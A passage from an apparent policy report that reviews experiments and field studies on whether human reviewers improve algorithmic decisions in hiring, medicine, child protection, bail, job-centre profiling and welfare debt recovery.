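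Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight did not prevent discrimination. That is fair when the professionals are compared with others who had no program. But a deployer might otherwise let the software decide alone. Compared with that, the professionals must have considerably weakened the generic program's preference for men, since they rejected so much of its advice. Doing so made the decisions less accurate, and they rejected the fair program's advice just as readily.

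The researchers also tested whether even a fair program could help a prejudiced person discriminate. For example, a recruiter might hire a man unless the woman is at least two points better. If the woman's true quality is 7 and the man's is 6, a recruiter who learns this from an accurate program hires the man. Without the program, he might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. The researchers did not find this effect in the experiment. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without a program.

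The professionals had little insight into their own behaviour. They rated the generic program and the fair one as equally fair, despite what the researchers had told them. Those who said they had relied on the program were no more likely than the others to have followed it. A deployer that asks its caseworkers how much they rely on a score may therefore learn very little.

#### What the interviews added

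The team then interviewed 13 of the professionals for an hour each. These professionals repeated part of the task while thinking aloud, and seven later joined group workshops. Many saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. One asked whose perspective to take, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people."

This suggests a reason the warning had so little effect. A reviewer who knows that a program discriminates may still accept its advice because she thinks the company would want her to. She would then lack the fitting intentions that Sterz and colleagues list among the conditions for effective oversight. The interviews can't show how common this attitude is, since the 13 people were volunteers.

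Participants also asked for guidance on when to override the software, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Several believed they were better than software at seeing how an applicant's characteristics fitted together. The researchers suspect the opposite may be true. The software's model could take account of combinations, but the screen listed a separate grade for each characteristic, which made the software look as if it simply added them up.

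### Changes that made predictions worse

Another experiment isolated the effect of letting a person change the result. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland to predict how American school pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil, such as family socio-economic status and favourite subject. The experiment ran in autumn 2021, and just over half of the participants were students at the technical university ETH Zurich.

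Participants chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers selected the estimates so that the two sources never differed by more than two percentiles, and told participants that both were equally accurate on average. They required 108 participants to submit the estimate unchanged and let the other 184 adjust it.

People who couldn't change the model's estimates chose to use it 66 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for people who could, so human control made people more willing to use the model. But their changes made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 18.0 percentiles for people who could make changes and 17.4 for those who couldn't. People who could make changes were nevertheless more confident in the predictions they submitted.

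A loss of 0.6 percentiles hardly matters in itself. It is more worrying that participants were worst at correcting the largest errors. They changed 60 percent of the estimates furthest from the truth, compared with 64 percent of the others, and they made smaller changes to the badly wrong ones. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed to act as an "emergency brake".

A simple explanation is that the participants saw the same nine facts as the model. A reviewer could not tell from those facts that a pupil would do far better than her profile suggested, though her teacher might have known. The result is therefore strong evidence against having people reconsider a prediction from the same data, but much weaker evidence against review by someone who can find out more.

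### Accepting wrong or biased advice

In other experiments, people followed the software too closely. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had people screen résumés with simulated language models that preferred applicants of a particular race. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gives the sample as 528 people. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that they selected applicants from each group at equal rates without AI, but selected the favoured group up to 90 percent of the time with a biased model.

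The 90 percent is the highest figure, not an average, but it is still far above the 55 percent in the Commission's experiment. Several differences in design could explain the gap. Wilson's team matched the résumés for quality, so participants could use the recommendation to settle a tie. The professionals in the Commission's experiment received an explicit warning about the bias and earned more if they chose well. No single experiment has varied all these features, so it isn't clear which matters most.

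#### Radiologists and mammograms

Medical experiments show how much a wrong suggestion can impair the judgment of trained professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each image a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

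When the suggestion was correct, about 80 percent of the radiologists' ratings were correct at every level of experience. When it was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell to 20 percent for inexperienced radiologists, 25 percent for moderately experienced ones and 46 percent for very experienced ones.

The supposed AI was right about 28 of the 40 images, or 70 percent. Based on the net-gain formula and the reported averages, the inexperienced radiologists would have got about 62 percent right, the middle group 64 percent and the very experienced group 71 percent. Only the very experienced group did better than the suggestions they were checking, and only slightly.

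AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on a radiology news site, describes a newer pilot study in which ten readers examined a set of cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The analysis covered 60 cases. For cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the tool. But when the tool raised a false alarm, readers correctly cleared the case more often than they had without it.

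This difference matters for the imaginary city, where caseworkers see only the files that the program flags. A reviewer can examine a false alarm and reject it, but she has reason to move on when the program flags nothing. Readers in the pilot study looked slightly less closely at the cancers the tool had missed, but the study had only ten readers and the differences in their eye movements were small.

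#### Clinicians and explanations

Explaining why the software made a suggestion might help a reviewer spot a bad reason. Maia Jacobs and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. They asked 220 clinicians to read descriptions of patients with depression and choose an antidepressant, sometimes with a recommendation and one of several kinds of explanation. The researchers counted a choice as correct if it agreed with a consensus of specialists.

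Recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' accuracy overall, and wrong recommendations significantly reduced it when they came with a short, easy-to-understand explanation. A plausible reason can make a wrong answer more persuasive, at least to someone who cannot check it independently. This is a problem for a provider that relies on an explanation to meet its duty to help overseers interpret the output.

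### Selective adherence

A reviewer may also show selective adherence, accepting a recommendation more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. A caseworker who already suspects immigrants of fraud might accept a high fraud-risk score for a claimant with a foreign name but question the same score for anyone else. This could be worse than automation bias, because her overrides would correct the program's errors for some groups but not others.

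Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, compared the two tendencies in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants considered a hypothetical decision about teachers' employment contracts. They received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other evidence that contradicted it.

The first experiment, with 605 members of the public, found no automation bias. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the human expert's. The second, with 904 people, confirmed this and also varied the ethnic background of the person under assessment. Participants followed the advice more when it matched a stereotype, and this effect did not differ significantly between the algorithm and the expert. The researchers had suspected it would be stronger with the algorithm, because its apparent neutrality would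 give people more licence to act on their prejudices.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's finding about automation bias is narrower than it sounds, because they tested whether people defer to software more than to a human expert. Someone who deferred completely to both would show no automation bias on this measure but would be useless as a check on the software.

The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities relied on an algorithm that used nationality to predict risk. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the public for other reasons, and the experiment had no group of officials tested before the scandal for comparison.

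Other evidence on awareness is mixed. The Commission's 2025 report cites an experiment in which only people aware of gender stereotypes in society relied less on a gender-biased program. But the warning in the Commission's own experiment did not make professionals follow the generic program any less than the fair one. Officials may learn more from a national scandal that ends careers than from two sentences on a screen.

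The same report cites research in which police officers followed an AI recommendation mainly when it matched their own judgment. That needn't involve prejudice, and experienced officers may often be right. But if officers follow the software only when it matches their judgment, it can't correct their mistakes, and the match may make both the officers and the software look more reliable than they are.

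### When people and AI do better together

In most of these experiments, people using software did worse than the software alone would have done. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone examined how general this pattern is by pooling 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

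On average, people working with an automated system did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. This loss was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations, and was concentrated in tasks where people made decisions, such as classifying or predicting something. Results were better in tasks where people created something, such as a text, although far fewer experiments tested these.

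Across the experiments, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent.

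Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can tell when a suggested species is absurd, but someone who can barely recognise a fake review has no good way to tell which AI answers to reject. This supports Bainbridge's argument that people can't reliably check a machine that performs better than they do with the same information.

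Most of these experiments tested systems much weaker than those of 2026. If the pattern still holds, reviewers will find it harder to improve on the predictions of better software. A deployer that wants a human reviewer to add accuracy would then have to give her something the software lacks, such as a conversation with the claimant.

An average across experiments can't show whether a particular deployer should use a reviewer. A hospital that now relies on doctors alone might gain from adding AI even if the combination did worse than the AI alone, because the hospital may have no lawful or acceptable way to let the AI decide on its own. The average also measures only task performance, not whether people were treated fairly or felt that they were.

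### Whether people find a decision fairer when a human intervenes

In two earlier experiments, participants found AI decisions no fairer with a person supervising. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, suspected that this was because the person only supervised. They instead described a person who received the AI's output as advice and made the decision.

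Researchers interviewed 21 people who let out their homes to tourists, then ran an online experiment with 223 others. Participants read about a city that used AI to look for illegal holiday rentals, a scenario based on a system proposed in Amsterdam. In one version, the AI assessed a reported address and the owner received a warning letter based only on the AI's output. In the other, a civil servant evaluated the output and used her own judgment to decide whether to send the letter. The experiment also varied the type of model and the source of its data.

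Participants rated the process with the civil servant as about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. They also considered it more competent, more honest and kinder to the people it affected. Perceived competence and honesty statistically accounted for the difference in fairness ratings, but perceived kindness did not. The average kindness rating was below the middle of the scale even for the process with a civil servant.

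The contrast with the earlier studies suggests that people care whether the human actually makes the decision. But no one in this experiment read about a human who only supervised, so there is still no direct comparison. The studies also differed in method and subject. Six of the 21 people interviewed made comments that reflected their past dealings with public authorities, and someone who has had bad experiences with officials may be less reassured by the presence of another.

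The experiment also reveals a risk that descriptions of human oversight could mislead claimants. Participants judged a description of a civil servant who uses her own judgment, and the imaginary city could give its claimants the same description even if its caseworkers signed refusals without reading them.

### Conditions that experiments leave out

The stakes in most of these experiments were tiny. A banker in the Commission's experiment who followed the generic program throughout could expect to earn about 43 cents more, and an applicant lost a few euros at most. People may take less care when so little depends on the answer, which would make reviewers look worse in experiments than they are. But participants had no reason to fear blame for an override, so they may have disagreed with the software more freely than they would at work.

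Error rates are artificial too. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 30 percent of the later suggestions were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the experiment's figures directly to practice, partly because the system was only simulated. Researchers use so many errors because, if only one suggestion in a hundred were wrong, most sets of 40 images would contain no errors and couldn't show how people respond to them. But a one-hour session with frequent errors can't show how well someone stays alert for a mistake that comes once a week.

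Experimenters also select their reviewers more strictly than many employers do. In the Commission's experiment, the researchers excluded about a third of the professionals who began because they failed comprehension questions. They also excluded anyone who finished in less than five minutes. These exclusions are sensible in research, but a benefits office with a backlog may depend on reviewers like those excluded, and may praise those who work quickly.

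None of the participants had a manager. The professionals whom the Commission's team interviewed said company policy would guide their decisions, so the experiment left out an influence they considered important. Reviewers in these experiments also couldn't telephone an applicant, ask a colleague or request another document. Human oversight might therefore work better in a well-run office than the experiments suggest, and worse in a badly run one.

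Behaviour at work can differ greatly from behaviour in experiments. Prison staff in Catalonia agree 96.8 percent of the time with RisCanvi, a program they use to assess whether inmates will reoffend, according to figures cited in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants changed 63 percent of the estimates they saw, although accepting one took no effort because the answer was already filled in.

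## What studies of real decisions show

Researchers who study real cases have to find out later whether a child was injured or a defendant came back to court. They can rarely choose which cases a program scores. One research team in child protection was able to randomise which cases were scored, and its trial is the best evidence so far that people and a program can work well together.

### A randomised trial in child protection

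*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a trial in a large county in Colorado. Every weekday morning, teams of about five social workers there review new reports of child abuse or neglect. They have only minutes to decide whether to send an investigator to a family, and they send one in about 30 percent of cases.

The county gave the teams a program that scores each child from 1 to 20 on how likely the authorities are to place the child in foster care within two years. The score depends mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and not at all on the new allegation. A child can therefore score 20 when the caller describes nothing that legally counts as abuse, or score low when the caller describes a sexual assault. The score came with no recommendation, and workers could ignore it.

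Between November 2020 and March 2022, the trial randomly assigned whether teams could see a household's score. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The sample included 4,681 children. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

Grimon and Mills then checked hospital records across the state. They combined six kinds of visit that can point to maltreatment, such as those for injuries and exposure to drugs, into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores the teams could see, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21 percent, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, but this drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the index. The evidence is therefore encouraging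 but not conclusive.

The teams achieved this by choosing better which families to investigate, not by following the scores. They investigated about as many families as before, and no more of the high-scoring children. Investigators recorded injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent when the scores were hidden. The teams' notes also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often. Grimon and Mills think that with the score, workers didn't have to piece together a family's history and could concentrate on what the new report added to it. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the teams noted uncertainty.

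The effects on disparities are less certain. When the teams could not see the scores, girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children suffered more harm than other children. These gaps shrank by 50 to 80 percent when the teams saw the scores, but the reductions were not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to a problem with a software command. Seeing the scores also reduced investigations of low-scoring Black children far more than investigations of other low-scoring children, but the sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of that change is very uncertain.

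#### The comparison with the program alone

The law didn't allow the program to decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if it had. They took the families whose scores were hidden and supposed that the program would have selected the 30 percent of children with the highest scores for investigation. They used the real outcome where the team had made the same choice. They assumed that children whom only the team had chosen to investigate would have been no worse off without a visit. For children whom only the program would have selected, they tried a range of assumptions about how much a visit helps.

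Even on these terms, which favour the program, children did about as well when teams decided with the scores as when the program decided alone. The program alone would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided workers did, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm. The randomised part of the study shows that the program helped people make decisions, but the finding that people with the scores made better decisions than the program alone depends on a model.

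### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

A technical fault in Pennsylvania provided a more direct test of whether people notice a program's mistakes. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a similar score for its child-protection hotline in August 2016. If the predicted risk of foster care was high enough, the program flagged the case, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong.

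In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared the scores workers saw with those they should have seen. Workers paid attention to the program. After its launch, the investigation rate rose from 65 to 77 percent for families who met the criteria for a flag, and fell from 61 to 49 percent for the others. But workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 70 percent higher than for a family with the same true score displayed correctly. The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves.

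The workers seem to have been less good at resisting false flags. Fogliato and colleagues found a slight tendency towards automation bias in cases where a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. This fits the theory that people override less when overriding has a downside for them.

The fault didn't affect families at random, which weakens the study. A query that wrongly returns zero changes little for a family with no history, so most families whose scores were too low probably had long records. Workers may have worried about these families for reasons that even the correct score didn't capture. Among the families they investigated, those whose scores were too low had almost three times the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened. This suggests that the overrides were often right, but also that these families differed from others with the same true score.

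Workers in Allegheny County also reduced the gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children to 9 percent, from the 20 percent that the program alone would have produced. This finding comes from another study of the county, cited by Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*

Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, found that people on parole reoffended less when officers overrode the program's recommendation and supervised them more closely. But closer supervision might reduce reoffending whoever receives it, so the result alone doesn't show that the officers chose the right people.

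### Bail judges and their overrides

The strongest evidence against overrides comes from judges' decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. A program scored the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 percent of its recommendations to release and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain.

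#### Outcomes seen only for released defendants

It is hard to tell whether these overrides were good decisions. If a judge detains someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have come to court. The same problem affects lenders, who never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and employers, who never see the work of people they didn't hire.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 miss court or are arrested again, a misconduct rate of 15 percent. At the same release rate, the program would free the 80 defendants with the lowest scores. But the judge detained ten of those 80, so no one knows how those ten would have behaved if released. The release rates need to match because otherwise a strict judge might look skilled merely for releasing few people.

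Angelova and colleagues compared judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The court's shift system assigned defendants to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. Some judges released almost everyone with a score below a certain level, and the conduct of those defendants is a good guide to how the whole group would behave. Where no judge released quite everyone, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the judge's release rate, then extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent. They repeated this for different score levels to estimate the program's misconduct rate at any judge's release rate.

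In the example, if an estimated 10 of the program's 80 defendants would have misbehaved, its misconduct rate would be 12.5 percent, and the judge's decisions would have added 2.5 percentage points. Without the comparison between judges, the data would be consistent with anywhere from 0 to 98 percent of the judges doing worse than the program, depending on what one assumed about the detained defendants.

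#### The results for most judges

The researchers estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the program. On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 69 percent of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, though this figure is imprecise.

The misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9 percent, and the estimated rate if the judges had released everyone was 14.7 percent. By that estimate, releasing everyone would have led to more misconduct in total. About 15 of every 100 defendants would have misbehaved, compared with about 13 when the judges released 83 of every 100. But another 17 people would have avoided jail before trial.

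The method assumes that judges aim only to prevent misconduct. That is reasonable here, because the law allows them to consider nothing else. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only new violent offences, or weighted each offence by its cost to society.

#### What the better judges did differently

The more accurate judges overrode the program about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups differed in how they used information the program lacked. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address, and too little to warnings from court staff, such as that a defendant might threaten a witness. They also overreacted to alarming cases. After hearing about a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people, but misconduct rates did not detectably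 improve.

They also relied more on cash bail, which tends to free defendants who can pay. The more accurate judges were more likely to order addiction treatment or counselling. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, whereas the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Years of experience, gender and political party did not predict which judges were more accurate, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the more accurate group.

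The judges had little opportunity to learn anything that would justify an override. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing.

The prospect of public blame can make judges follow an algorithm more often without making their decisions more accurate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing a competitive election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual habits. Defendants' misconduct rates barely changed.

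### Race, age and overrides

Judges in Kentucky increased racial disparities, unlike child-protection workers, who reduced them. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier study by the economist Alex Albright of a Kentucky bail reform that made lenient treatment the default for defendants with lower risk scores. Judges overrode this default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Fogliato and colleagues add that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely, so the increase was partly due to differences between counties.

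Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a lenient recommendation increased judges' lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an article published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, points out that judges changed their decisions even though the program's predictions stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, for example by reducing the blame if a released defendant commits a crime.

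The evidence on race is thinner for sentencing than for bail. In Virginia, according to Lee and colleagues' summary of a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, high risk scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time. This leniency may also affect racial disparities, because Black defendants in American criminal data tend to be younger than white ones (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, *Man and Machine*, 2026). It is a mistake only if prediction is all that matters, and a sentencing judge may also consider how much blame a 19-year-old deserves. The method that worked for bail therefore can't easily be used to distinguish good overrides from bad ones in sentencing.

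Human errors in Maryland's sentencing recommendations allowed a test much like the one in Allegheny County. Fogliato and colleagues recount that judges gave more lenient sentences for violent offences when the recommendation was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the research and concluded that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They found little evidence on when overriding the scores makes those decisions better or worse.

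### Different scores for the same college applicant

A program's score can depend on arbitrary choices by the people who build it, such as how many years of data they use. Lee and colleagues tested whether such choices affect who gets into a selective American university. They built two models that predicted admission about equally well, one using one year of past applications and the other using two. The models gave 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants different scores on a scale of 1 to 10. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

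Applicants who got the higher of their two scores were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. But the university admitted only about 4 percent of the applicants on whom the models disagreed, so even a one-point effect would raise such an applicant's chances by a quarter.

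The experiment also can't show why the scores mattered so little. The officers may have weighed them sensibly against essays and references, or hardly looked at them. An officer who ignored every score would avoid the errors in the scores but also miss any useful information in them. Lee and colleagues say their result doesn't establish that the officers were performing real oversight.

### Human, algorithmic and combined recruiting

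Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed the logs of Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, for 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. Jobindex's recruiters search a CV database and contact candidates who might suit a vacancy. A program first offers the recruiters a list of 100 candidates, which they can consult or skip.

The researchers divided the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment by this narrow measure. The ratio was 0.81 when recruiters skipped the program's list and 0.85 when they consulted it. If recruiters had automatically contacted the candidates at the top of the list, the ratio would have been 0.70. Kaya and Bogers suspect the program learned to favor men from a time when recruiters could still see names and photos.

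Recruiters clearly made the program's selection more balanced. The program's effect on the balance of the recruiters' own selection is much less certain, because they chose when to consult it. The program's lists were already slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters consulted it, which suggests that these vacancies were different from the start. The paper's text also gives the improvement as 0.063, although the ratios in its table differ by only 0.041.

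A ratio closer to 1 does not necessarily mean a fairer choice, because the calculation counts everyone with a searchable CV, whether or not they are qualified for the vacancy. If a month's vacancies were mostly for electricians, a fair recruiter would contact more men, because most electricians in the database are men.

### Why the results differ

In these studies, child-protection workers knew what the caller had said and knew that the program lacked this information, so they could see where their own judgment was needed. Bail judges had a few extra details in a written report but no clear idea of which ones mattered. Such details can be useful, as the better judges show, but most judges would have done better to ignore them. An overseer therefore needs relevant information that the program lacks and the skill to tell it from distractions.

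Feedback may explain why experience didn't make judges better. A judge can learn that a defendant she released committed a crime, but she never learns whether one she detained would have behaved well. Judges learn caution from such one-sided feedback, and the less accurate judges reacted to alarming cases with caution. Child-protection workers also get incomplete feedback, since they may never learn what happened to a family they didn't investigate. In Colorado, however, each worker had to persuade the rest of the team, so a colleague could challenge a weak argument at once. Grimon and Mills found no sign that the program's benefit grew as workers gained experience with it, and no study here varied feedback directly.

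The time people spend on a decision probably matters too. In Colorado, the program helped most in cases the team discussed for at least 15 minutes, while the bail hearings took less than five minutes. In Denmark, the candidates whom recruiters examined most closely were also the most evenly balanced between men and women. But difficult cases take longer, and recruiters look harder at people they already like, so neither pattern proves that more time leads to better decisions.

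Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of baseline, which also mattered in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

| Study | People with the program, compared with people alone | People with the program, compared with the program alone |
|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills, child protection | Less harm to children (randomised) | Similar harm and smaller disparities in investigations (modelled) |
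| Fogliato and colleagues, child protection | Similar disparities; a larger share of investigated families received services | Smaller disparities |
| Angelova and colleagues, bail | Not measured | More misconduct at the same release rate for 90 percent of judges |
| Kaya and Bogers, recruiting | Slightly more balanced by gender, but recruiters chose when to use the program | More balanced by gender |

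The bail study doesn't show that the city's judges would have decided better without the program, and they might have done even worse. The Colorado trial doesn't prove that a county already using such a program needs people to check it. The imaginary city would have to thoroughly investigate a random sample of refused claims to find out how many of its program's refusals caseworkers would correctly reverse.

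## What regulators and inquiries found in deployed systems

The British regulator, the ICO, talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about the software they use to choose between job applicants. Most believed that the software only supported decisions made by people. *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO's report on these talks, concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions.

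The employers took part voluntarily, and an employer that expects to fail has little reason to volunteer, so practice elsewhere may be worse. The ICO looked at their procedures and some of their paperwork, and it stresses that its findings don't come from an audit or investigation. It says "many" or "most" employers fell short but gives no count. The ICO's *Key findings* adds that the work did not cover outcomes, so it doesn't show how many good applicants the software turned away.

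### Real review for some applicants only

The tools typically scored how well an applicant suited the job, using written answers, test results or an interview transcript. Employers told hiring managers to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and choose manually who advanced to the next stage. The employers considered this manual step meaningful human involvement.

The ICO's objection concerns low-scoring applicants. It frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review these applicants' scores or answers, according to *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the same report. The employers could not consistently show what they did to stop managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications.

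One of the ICO's case studies describes a recruitment tool that marks each applicant red, amber or green and lets the manager read everyone's answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but in practice she concentrates on the greens, may review some ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, although a person clicked the button. Successful applicants in the same round get a human decision, because someone has weighed up their score, profile and answers.

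An average review time can hide rejections that received almost no review. Suppose a manager spends ten minutes on each of 200 applicants and three seconds on each of the other 800. The average is about two minutes, which might look reasonable for a first sift. An employer that wants to know whether its rejections are real decisions needs to measure the time spent on rejections separately.

The neglect is mostly due to the number of applications. In another of the ICO's examples, a company receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. Reading each one for five minutes would take more than 830 hours, or about 22 weeks of one recruiter's time, and 99 percent of that time would be spent on people the company won't hire. The ICO found a tension between efficiency and real review, which was most noticeable where employers rejected people.

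The ICO also doesn't accept human involvement in designing a tool as a substitute for human involvement in individual decisions. Managers and psychologists may help to set the weights behind a score, but they do so long before a particular person applies. The ICO doesn't count every automatic rejection as a decision, however. Some employers began with yes-or-no questions, for example on the right to work in the UK, and filtered out anyone who gave the wrong answer. In the ICO's view, this enforces a fixed rule without evaluating the applicant. That is a reasonable reading of the law, but an applicant who ticks the wrong box by mistake may be rejected without anyone noticing.

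Employers that didn't think they were automating decisions hadn't put the legal safeguards in place, and their privacy notices told applicants too little. Many had ordinary procedures for contesting a recruitment decision, which the ICO considers a good basis to build on. It now expects employers either to review every applicant properly or to automate openly and provide the safeguards. MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026), which carries the ICO's 31 March announcement, reports that 16 companies had acted on the ICO's recommendations.

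### Poland's job centres

The ICO did not report how often managers disagreed with a score, but Poland's labour ministry collected such figures. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles according to their supposed "employment potential". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe the program in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. It used 24 questions, eight of which it filled in from existing records. A counsellor asked the rest in an interview and chose each answer from a fixed list. About a third of people were put in the third profile, and in practice most of them got no help.

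Counsellors could change the profile but did so in only 0.58 percent of cases, and about half of them had never done so.

Counsellors had little time to form a view of their own. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. The average interview in December that year took 5.2 minutes, which leaves about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions the counsellor had to ask. The following year, 69 percent of interviews lasted four minutes or less. One understaffed office dealt with 60 to 70 people a day.

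The software also discouraged counsellors from changing profiles. A counsellor who changed one had to type in a justification, which the ministry could inspect, while accepting the profile required no explanation. A message highlighted in green also reminded her that the system registered all changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. Sterz and colleagues warned about this arrangement, in which staff have extra paperwork only when they disagree with the system.

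Even the guidance on when to change a profile did little to make staff question the program, and focused more on the claimant's honesty than on the quality of the score. The training materials told counsellors that they could change a profile if an unemployed person's attitude didn't seem to match their answers. The ministry worried that people would give false answers to get help, and advised counsellors to hide the list of possible answers from them.

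Yet counsellors strongly influenced the results at an earlier stage. They decided how to explain a question, whether to ask it at all, and which box came closest to the reply. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work included neither homelessness nor a criminal record. For a homeless person, one counsellor would enter "too much competition" if the only problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and poor job-seeking skills if the problem was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person was placed in the third profile whatever the program calculated. A later article, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), describes such practices as working around the system without overtly correcting it.

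The share of changed profiles therefore understates how much counsellors shaped the outcomes. But this hidden influence was a poor safeguard, because unemployed people couldn't see which answer the counsellor had ticked and had no right to appeal against the profile. The workaround for homeless people could also push them into the group that got the least help.

*How Context Matters*, a more recent study of the same program, argues that earlier research on oversight concentrated on people's cognitive limitations and neglected the setting they work in. The Polish case supports this criticism, because even a counsellor with perfect judgment and no automation bias would still have had five minutes, seen a warning on her screen and worried about her supervisor.

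Institutions outside the job centres eventually intervened. The state audit office found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In a government evaluation, 44 percent of job centres called it useless in their daily work. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have determined which data the program could use. The government then decided to abolish the profiling by December 2019.

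### Robodebt

With Robodebt, the Australian government removed most of the human review from its checks for welfare overpayments. The welfare department had long compared the income that people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. According to the overview by the Royal Commission that later investigated Robodebt, reproduced on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), the department used to pick out about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment, and a compliance officer examined each one by hand. Under Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015 and went online in September 2016, claimants had to explain the discrepancy themselves. If they didn't, the department could calculate a debt from their averaged income.

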